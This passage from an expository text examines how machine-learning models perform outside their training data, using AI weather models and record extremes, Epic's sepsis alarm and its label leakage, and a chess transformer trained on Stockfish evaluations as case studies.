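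Zhang and colleagues took three precautions against the dilemma. They reported errors on all weather alongside errors on records. They compared how many real records each model forecast at a given rate of false alarms, which penalises exaggeration. They ran a test on cases where both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES did better in the last two tests.

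Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison is unfair because the AI models predict an average, while HRES is a single simulation with peaks at full strength. This difference cannot explain the whole gap, because in the example above, simulations drawn at random from the same bell curve would also average 38°C on the record days. If HRES comes closer on average, it must contain better information about those days, systematically predict values closer to the extremes, or benefit from the choice of reference data.

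The choice of reference data matters a great deal. In the main benchmark, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice by measuring the AI models' errors against ERA5 and HRES's errors against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. The table shows typical errors, in degrees, in two-day forecasts of the 2020 heat records found in ERA5.

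| Model | Measured against ERA5 | Measured against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

The AI models and HRES each have the smaller error when the reference is the dataset they learned or started from. For wind records, however, HRES had the smaller error against both references, so the evidence against the AI models is stronger there. Zhang and colleagues had also compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather using only the operational analysis. HRES did better, even though the operational GraphCast had been fine-tuned on analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

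### What networks do beyond their data

Two known tendencies of neural networks might produce a soft cap. The first concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Suppose a small network has learned x² from examples between 0 and 3:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2)

This function is exact at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and close in between. Above 2, every unit is a straight line, so their sum is too, and it rises by 5 for each increase of 1 in x. At x = 5 the network returns 19 instead of 25, and at x = 10 it returns 44 instead of 100. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that trained two-layer ReLU networks quickly become linear outside the training range. They extrapolate well only if the true relation is also nearly linear.

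*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) describes a different tendency, in which a network's predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move further from the training data. This constant is roughly the best guess the network could make without any input, which under squared error is the average label.

Neither tendency matches the apparent cap well. A straight line has no ceiling and could overshoot as easily as undershoot, depending on how the true relation bends. Drift towards a constant would pull forecasts in the observed direction, but towards average weather rather than the old record. If a network predicts the change over the next six hours, its forecasts would drift towards the average change, which might leave a heatwave roughly as it was. Both findings also concern unusual inputs, but a heat record is an unusual output, and the input several days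 earlier may be fairly ordinary.

The models can forecast temperatures beyond the local record, so the record is not a hard ceiling. In the repeat by Van Velthoven and colleagues, GraphCast predicted 3,888 heat records two days ahead, compared with 5,489 for HRES. At ten days, GraphCast's count had fallen to 1,966, and FuXi's count of cold records had dropped from 694 to 19. Averaging over possible outcomes would produce such a decline, because their range widens with time and their mean moves towards normal weather. But Pangu-Weather's count of heat records fell only from 4,728 to 4,100, so averaging may not affect all the models equally. An internal cap in the networks is still a conjecture, because these studies measured forecasts and did not trace how the networks computed them.

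### Training without the strongest cyclones

An experiment that changes only the training data gives more direct evidence about extrapolation. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained the AI weather model FourCastNet on different versions of ERA5. For one version, they removed every sample with sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Because strong cyclones have low central pressure, this excluded roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5, the upper part of the hurricane scale. As a control, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each dataset, each from different random starting weights.

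The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. Networks trained on the full data or the control data forecast the storms' intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. Networks trained without strong storms did much worse. When a forecast started shortly before the storm passed 988 hPa, the predicted storm strengthened for about a day, then almost stopped strengthening, and its pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the networks predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

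This failure did not show up in overall accuracy. The networks trained without strong storms forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms as well as the others did.

The predicted weakening resembles the drift towards familiar answers more than it resembles linear continuation. The resemblance is only partial, because the forecasts stayed near the edge of the training range and did not return to average tropical pressure. The experiment covered one model and one type of weather, but Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to behave similarly because they learn in much the same way.

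Two other versions of the training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. The networks trained on them still forecast many Category 5 storms in that basin with pressures well below 970 hPa, so they had applied something they learned from strong cyclones in other basins. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not have the same effect. All the networks had trained on many such storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these storms are driven by a different mechanism and have a different relation between wind and pressure.

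### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

On 16 April 2024, a storm brought 144 mm of rain to Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier. In ERA5, the average rainfall over a 100 by 100 km box around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that box in the training data was 33 mm.

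GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) considers two explanations. GraphCast might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai or learned from storms of similar strength elsewhere, which the paper calls translocation. The researchers found many storms in the training data with similar dynamics and as much rain or more, all in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The wind and humidity around Dubai were also each within the local training range, and only their combination, the northward flow of moisture, was far outside it.

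GraphCast's network can draw on distant places. When Sun and colleagues traced which inputs affected its rainfall forecast for Dubai, they found that inputs from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific influenced it after a single six-hour step. This is compatible with translocation but doesn't establish it. A proper test would require retraining GraphCast without the similar storms, which the researchers considered too expensive. GraphCast also poorly forecast some of the heaviest rainstorms in the hemisphere, for which the training data contained few stronger examples from anywhere.

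Training on the same examples from elsewhere was not sufficient for FuXi, though. It predicted the time and place of the Dubai storm five days ahead but forecast a peak below 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event fairly accurately, so Dubai is evidence that an AI model can match a physics-based model on a local record, but not that it can outperform one.

A local record can still be within the training distribution. England had never recorded 40°C before July 2022, but the global training data contain many days that hot from other countries. The same kind of coverage helped CLIP with drawings.

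*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a possible case of real extrapolation. The researchers trained a rainfall generator without the 96 storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, that had the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity. The generator still produced storms more extreme than those in its training data. But it received each storm's initial rainfall and a setting for extreme storms, and it had to produce a range of plausible storms, which is easier than forecasting the right one.

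### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of typically about 50 forecasts, instead of a single average. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed the old record, the forecast probability of a new record is 30%. Researchers can then score these probabilities on all days, whether or not a record fell, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma. One measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the record falls and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't.

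Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same history. Two studies from October 2026 tested this on 2022 weather, and in both, AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat. Wessel and colleagues found that, for heat records three days ahead, Brier scores (lower is better) were 24% lower for Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and 21% lower for an operational version of its GenCast model than for the physics ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but its Brier score was still worse than those of the AI models.

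Measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported the ranking, but both AI ensembles completely missed about half of the records set at those stations. The ranking was inconsistent when the researchers used ERA5 as the reference.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles using a score that also accounts for the size of a record. When measured against ERA5, all four beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records, by 18% to 41% two days ahead and by 2% to 17% ten days ahead. Wind results were mixed, and one model did worse than the physics ensemble throughout.

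A model can score better overall without forecasting records better when they occur. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat two days ahead came from cases where no record was broken, so the model was mostly better at avoiding false alarms. When heat records were broken, its forecasts were about 3% worse than those of the physics ensemble. Its gains on the most extreme cold records, by contrast, came from cases where a record was broken. Events far beyond the old record were scarce, and the most extreme heat group contained only 28 combinations of place and time.

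The November 2026 review by Messori and colleagues still concludes that physics-based models are generally better at forecasting record-breaking weather. But it covers only peer-reviewed papers, and almost all the evaluations of records in those papers used models trained to predict averages. The new results undermine the broad claim that AI models cannot forecast local records. They do not contradict the cyclone experiment's finding, because neither study withheld similar events from training.

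### Why tracks are easier than intensity

AI models are consistently good at forecasting the tracks of tropical cyclones but weaker at forecasting their intensity. In the studies that Messori and colleagues review, GraphCast, GenCast and FuXi generally beat physics-based or official forecasts on storm tracks. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three AI models forecast the track as well as a US physics-based model did, but unlike that model, they made the low-level winds too weak.

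Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that newer AI ensembles also forecast storm tracks better but underestimate winds. They tested FGN, the design behind WeatherNext 2, on tropical cyclones from 2025. FGN gave better probabilities for the storm's position than the physics ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms. But FGN's strongest winds were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics ensemble's stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

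The networks trained without strong cyclones could still predict where one would go because winds on a much larger scale than the storm carry it along. These winds are rarely unusual, even around a record-breaking cyclone. Intensity, however, depends on the storm's small core, where an unprecedented cyclone is unlike the training examples.

Training with squared error adds to the problem because it favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm with winds of 50 metres per second is equally likely to reach either of two places, and the wind elsewhere is 10. The forecast that minimises squared error is 30 in both places, which gets the storm's average position right but makes its peak wind far too low. Ensembles can avoid this by putting the storm in one place in half of the forecasts and in the other place in the rest. Their winds may still be too weak, because ERA5,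 which supplies their training labels, underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. FGN was trained further on ECMWF's operational analyses, but its storm intensities remained closer to those in ERA5.

*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather forecast cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

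### Combining physics and learning

Some hybrid systems use an AI model for the large-scale pattern and a physics-based model for local detail. In one case reviewed by Messori and colleagues, a regional physics model used Pangu-Weather's forecast for conditions at the edges of its area. This extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days for the July 2023 floods in northern China. More often, a learned model corrects the output of a physics-based one. Messori and colleagues found that hybrid methods systematically improved on physics alone, though their skill can still fall in extreme or unusual conditions.

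Another approach is to add simulated extremes to the training data. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a network on 100 years of weather from a simplified climate model. On its own, the network gave wrong frequencies even for heatwaves that occur every few decades. But the researchers could use its forecasts to identify which of the climate model's simulations were heading towards a heatwave. They copied those simulations, stopped less promising ones and corrected the probabilities to account for this selection. With 400 simulations running at a time, they obtained accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 simulated years.

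In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) applied gradient descent to the starting weather instead of a network's weights. Small changes to the conditions before Hurricane Fiona of 2022 produced a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's.

Such storms could serve as labels for events that no historical archive contains. But a network trained on them would also learn the errors of the model that simulated them. Messori and colleagues say that training on simulations of warmer climates is largely untested for record-breaking weather.

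## A sepsis alarm used in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in a large share of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Independent tests found it much less accurate than Epic had reported. Differences between patients may be one reason, but the model also learned from questionable labels and from inputs that reveal what doctors already suspect.

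### From patient record to alert

The Epic Sepsis Model is far simpler than the neural networks behind CLIP or Whisper. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each item x in a patient's record by a weight w, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ)))

The items include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures. The training loss also penalizes large weights, which discourages the model from relying on chance patterns. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits) from three health systems.

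According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic labeled a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis. It set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes on a scale of 0 to 100. It alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold, which Epic recommended setting between 5 and 8. Every hospital received the same weights. By 2021 the model had 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals between them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

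### The first independent test

Researchers usually judge such a model by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of sepsis patients who score above it against the share of other patients who do. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. If 7 of 100 patients have sepsis, there are 7 × 93 = 651 ways to pair a patient who has it with one who doesn't. A model with an AUC of 0.63 ranks about 410 of these pairs correctly.

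Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reported that figure in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre. Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83.

The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but staff see only the alerts that one threshold produces. Michigan Medicine used a threshold of six. The counts below follow from the study's totals.

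| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Of the 6,971 patients with an alert, 843 had sepsis, or 12%. Staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. At a hospital where 2% of patients had sepsis instead of 7%, they would have to assess about 26, assuming the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

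Doctors were already treating many of the 843 patients. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so the alarm flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up.

Epic replied that the threshold was too low for ordinary ward staff but would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals should tune it before use. Epic also pointed to the 183 patients who might not have been missed with the model's help. Its point about alert burden is fair, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms. But a higher threshold would also have caught fewer than 33% of cases, and changing the threshold would not affect the AUC.

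### Billing codes and definitions of sepsis

Michigan Medicine was not among the three health systems that supplied the training data, and it treats many complicated cases. Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may therefore come from ordinary distribution shift, because the model was tested on different patients from those it was trained on. But Wong, Otles and colleagues also defined sepsis differently, using criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) instead of billing codes.

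Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis and its onset, and was not wrong. He considers billing codes a poor guide to who had sepsis, because practices vary between hospitals and departments. The model had learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. A held-out test at the training hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because it would have used the same labels. The subtitles used to train Whisper had a similar fault, because they did not always match what people said.

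*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) later tested how much the measured accuracy of Epic's revised model depends on the definition of sepsis. It compared one set of the model's scores, from 198,494 encounters at the Massachusetts health system Mass General Brigham, with three official definitions. The AUC was 0.85 under the CDC's definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the definition most common in research), and 0.94 under one derived from Medicare's quality rules. The model had been trained on Sepsis-3, but its AUC was highest under the Medicare-derived definition.

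A difference of 0.09 is about two-thirds of the 0.13 gap between Michigan's result and the bottom of Epic's range. It comes from another model, so it doesn't show how much of the original gap came from the labels, but it makes a large contribution plausible.

### Inputs that reveal what doctors suspect

Doctors order antibiotics and blood cultures (tests for bacteria in the blood) when they suspect a serious infection. An order is therefore a good predictor of sepsis, but an alarm adds little once the order is in the record. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) call this label leakage. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, they tested its effect on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine by changing which of the model's scores they counted.

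| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases with an alert | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or tests for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. Excluding only the scores after the blood culture order reduced the AUC to 0.53, while excluding only those after the order for fluids left it at 0.61.

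Predicting earlier is also harder for any model because the record contains less information. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues trained a simple model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they counted only its scores from before treatment. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so as a rough estimate, more than half of its drop may come from the harder task and the rest from the missing orders.

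The scoring method may have lowered both figures. It represents each hospitalisation by its highest eligible score. A patient without sepsis can have several days of eligible scores, while a patient with sepsis may have only those from the few hours before the first order, which leaves less time for a high score. This could explain how a model performs slightly below chance.

All of this can happen without a change in patients. Antibiotic orders probably predict sepsis as well in Michigan as they did in the training data. They resemble a shortcut only if the hours before anyone suspects sepsis count as a separate test condition, and an alarm would be most useful in those hours. Training on more patients from the same hospitals would not correct this, because it would only estimate the weight on antibiotic orders more precisely.

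### Nine hospitals and their patients

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

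Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained each hospital's figures for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The AUCs at the nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12%, had the lowest AUCs, 0.54 and 0.56. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUC is −0.80 across all nine hospitals but only −0.21 without these two, so the link depends largely on them.

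A higher sepsis rate alone could not lower the AUC, because pure label shift does not change the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. Something else must differ between these hospitals, such as how ill the patients without sepsis are, or how staff record and treat infections.

At Mass General Brigham, the revised model's AUC depended strongly on which patients without sepsis were included. Under Sepsis-3, it was 0.89 over all encounters but only 0.75 among people admitted to hospital from the emergency department. About two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Most of those patients were easy to tell apart from someone with sepsis, so including them raised the AUC.

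A shift can also change the number of alerts without changing how the model ranks patients. Michigan Medicine reported in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* that alerts surged when COVID-19 arrived. But Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it about equally well among patients with and without COVID-19.

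The review by Patel and colleagues at Northwell, a New York health system, covers 22 external validations of seven Epic tools. Only three of the validations concern sepsis, with a pooled AUC of 0.65. These are the nine-hospital study and the two Michigan studies described above, so the review adds little independent evidence about the sepsis model. The Michigan studies also cover overlapping periods at the same centre and probably share some patients. Results for Epic's other tools vary. A model that predicts general deterioration did about as well as Epic had reported (0.79 against 0.80), while one that predicts death within a year or so did much worse (0.76 against 0.89).

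### A revised model with local training

Epic released a new version in 2022. It consists of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, and its training labels follow the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also train it on their own records, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

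Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had trained it locally. Their *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* also reports, for each site, the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Patients with alerts who had sepsis |
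|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The original model, run on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. These are a better baseline for the new version than the 0.63 from 2021, because the new study included emergency visits and used a different definition of sepsis. The new version also depends less on doctors' suspicions. When the study counted only scores from before the first relevant order, the new version's AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site.

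It still has practical weaknesses. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. An alarm that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of the total.

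Local training adds examples from the place where the model will work, which increases coverage. It is a sensible remedy for distribution shift, but it means we can learn little from these results about how well the model transfers to a new hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not assess the version without local training. Epic had changed the type of model and the labels at the same time, so they could not tell which change helped most.

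Even a model trained on a hospital's own data needs to be tested there. A threshold of 14 gave 60% sensitivity at Michigan, but Emory needed a threshold of 37 to reach the same sensitivity, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. Patel and colleagues recommend first running a model silently, as Mass General Brigham did, so that the software records scores without showing them to clinicians. They also recommend monitoring the model after launch. In its reply to the review, quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic agreed that local validation was important and added that most of the studies concerned first-generation models.

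### Sepsis Watch at a second health system

Sepsis Watch, a neural network from Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, appears to have transferred much better. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that it was trained on 42,000 inpatient encounters, about a tenth as many as Epic's first model. The model used many of the same kinds of input as Epic's, including medicines, but its labels came from a definition of sepsis that Duke's team had built from clinical data instead of bills.

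*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports AUCs between 0.906 and 0.960 for Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The results suggest that a model can perform consistently in a new health system without a very large training set.

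The result is only loosely comparable with those for Epic's model, because the setting and the definition of sepsis both differ. Emergency departments see many people with minor complaints, who are easy to rank below septic patients. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of alerts that are correct as the threshold varies, was less impressive, at 0.177 to 0.252. False alarms would therefore have outnumbered correct ones at most useful thresholds.

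### Pretraining on many tables

For photographs, training on a much broader collection reduced the loss under shift. Developers have tried something similar for tables of records with tabular foundation models, which train on large numbers of tables, often artificial ones. The user supplies a new table with labelled rows, and the model predicts the labels of further rows by in-context learning.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on three public datasets. One task was to predict which Americans vote, with labelled rows from other regions and test rows from the South. Another was to predict high lead levels in children's blood, with the data split by household poverty. The third was to predict repayment of home loans, with different repayment rates in the labelled and test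 rows.

Shift generally lowered the AUC, by 0.003 to 0.060. The loss was largest for childhood lead and smallest for voting. Models that did better on ordinary data also tended to do better under shift, as photo classifiers do. Loza and colleagues found no sign of robustness beyond this trend. They also compared models trained on real tables with models trained on artificial ones, but that comparison is unreliable because they put TabFM in the first group while describing its training data as artificial.

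The study did not test conventional models alongside the nine, so it shows that a loss remains but not whether broad pretraining reduces it. It also used no hospital records, which give a further reason to doubt that pretraining would help. A picture of a dog means much the same on any website, but an order for a lactate test may mean a strong suspicion of sepsis in one hospital and a routine check in another. A model could not learn which applies from thousands of unrelated tables.

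### Separating the causes after deployment

The most informative of these studies kept the model fixed and changed one part of the evaluation. Kamran and colleagues changed which scores counted, and Dutta and colleagues changed the definition of sepsis. Neither comparison involved new patients, so distribution shift cannot explain the differences they found. The nine-hospital study also kept the model fixed, but hospitals differ in their patients, record-keeping and treatment, so its correlations cannot separate the effects of each.

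An alarm in active use can also change the labels used to evaluate it. Suppose an alert prompts a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. Under Sepsis-3, those orders count as evidence of infection, so the alert may appear correct partly because of the orders it prompted. If the antibiotics then prevent organ damage, the patient may never meet the definition, and a useful alert would count as a false alarm. A silent test, in which clinicians do not see the alerts, avoids both problems. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge the first problem, though sepsis rates at their sites did not change noticeably when the new version arrived.

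A randomised trial at MetroHealth tested whether Epic's alarm benefits patients. MetroHealth reports that flagged emergency patients received antibiotics sooner, and spent more days alive and out of hospital, when their clinicians could see the warning. A model with a mediocre AUC may therefore still be useful if staff respond well to it. The trial cannot show why the AUC was lower in Michigan than in Epic's tests.

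To measure how much of the gap is due to distribution shift, researchers would have to run the original model at the three health systems that supplied its training data, using Michigan's definition of sepsis and counting the same scores. If the AUC there was also about 0.63, differences between the patients would explain little of the gap. Outsiders cannot run this test because Epic has not named the three systems.

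## A chess network trained on engine evaluations

Chess avoids some of the problems that make the sepsis results hard to interpret. Its rules are exact, a chess program can label almost any position, and researchers can publish all their training data. In 2024 Google DeepMind used chess to test how far supervised learning alone could replace search, which means trying out sequences of future moves. The resulting network reached grandmaster level against people online. A smaller version did much worse in games that began with the pieces shuffled. However, a different team's network followed the rules almost perfectly in far stranger positions.

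### 15 billion labels

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluates a move by searching through many possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to label positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. Removing duplicates left about 530 million positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single copy of the program about 24 years.

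Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted this score, c, into a win percentage:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 c))

A one-pawn advantage gives 59%, and a three-pawn advantage gives 75%. The researchers divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and labeled each move with the bin that contains its percentage.

The network is a transformer. Its input is a 77-character description of the position, followed by one possible move. The description covers the pieces, whose turn it is, some special moves that may still be available, and two move counters. The network returns a probability for each bin. To choose a move, a program runs the network on every legal move a in the position s and calculates the average

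Q(s, a) = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + p₁₂₈z₁₂₈

where zᵢ is the win percentage of bin i and pᵢ is its probability. It then plays the move with the highest Q. Suppose the network gives one move equal probabilities of being worth 60% and 70%, and another an 80% probability of being worth 55% and a 20% probability of being worth 90%. The averages are 65% and 62%, so the program plays the first move. It never examines the opponent's replies, so any foresight has to be in the weights already.

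The network depends on separate software to list the legal moves. When the researchers let a network of this kind choose among all conceivable moves, it chose a legal move in none of the opening positions they tested and in 10.5% of the puzzles. Illegal moves had no labels, so nothing in training lowered their scores.

### Playing strength

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated 100 Elo above an opponent should score about 64% of the points, and one rated 400 above should score about 91%. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of three sizes and compared them with the version of Stockfish that supplied the labels.

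| Player | Rating in the researchers' tournament | Lichess blitz rating, mostly against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million weights | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| 136 million weights | 2259 | 2156 | 94.5% |
| 270 million weights | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8% |

When the largest network played only humans, its Lichess rating was 2895, almost 600 points higher than against bots. The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost games while bots play on, the two groups' ratings are on different scales, and bots punish mistakes more severely. Strong players who reviewed the games found that in most of its losses to bots, the network lost because of a single tactical blunder.

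Memorisation cannot explain the puzzle results, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. The variety of that data was important. In a smaller experiment, a network solved 83.3% of puzzles when it trained on each distinct position equally often, but only 49.9% when common positions appeared as often as they do in real games. Improving the labels by giving Stockfish ten times as long for each evaluation did not raise the puzzle score.

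### What the current position leaves out

A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The network's input has no record of earlier positions, so it cannot show whether a position is a repeat. Stockfish had also evaluated each position on its own, so the labels did not reflect repetition either. Training on more games labelled this way would not solve the problem.

Ruoss and colleagues handled threefold repetition outside the network. If a move would cause a position to occur for the third time, the program sets that move's win percentage to 50%, the value of a draw, so it prefers another move when it is winning. The program checks only one move ahead, so an opponent can still force a repetition.

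The network could also fail to finish a game it was winning. The researchers had given every forced checkmate a value of 100%, however many moves it would take. By their formula, the top bin also includes any advantage of more than about 13 pawns. In one game, the smallest network could have forced mate in three moves but chose a move that led to mate in five. The slower mate would still have won the game, but the network may not carry out such a plan, because it evaluates the position afresh at every turn, with no record of its earlier choices, and can switch repeatedly between winning plans. The longer this goes on, the greater the risk of a draw or a losing mistake. The problem is partly due to the labels, since labels that favoured quicker mates would have made the network more likely to finish the game even without a memory.

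As a workaround, when the network's five best moves all score above 99% and Stockfish's evaluations agree, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. The version that earned the Lichess ratings therefore used some search, but only to finish games it was already winning.

Both faults can occur in positions typical of the training data, and fixing them requires different information rather than wider coverage. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose input includes the seven previous positions and markers for repetitions. It was rated 2466 in a tournament where DeepMind's largest network was rated 2299, and it needed about a third of the computation per move. The longer input may not be the reason, because the network also had a design suited to the geometry of the board and learned from a different engine's games. In early experiments,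 the repetition markers and other extra inputs made no noticeable difference to performance.

### Shuffled starting pieces

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, the same for both sides. The pieces move as usual, but memorised openings are of little use. Ruoss and colleagues had their 9-million-weight network play Chess960 against bots on Lichess. Its rating was 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary blitz chess. On a single scale, a player rated 515 points below an opponent would be expected to score about 5% of the points. But Lichess rates each variant separately, so the size of the drop is only approximate. The researchers concluded that the shift was too great for their models, although they tested only the smallest one.

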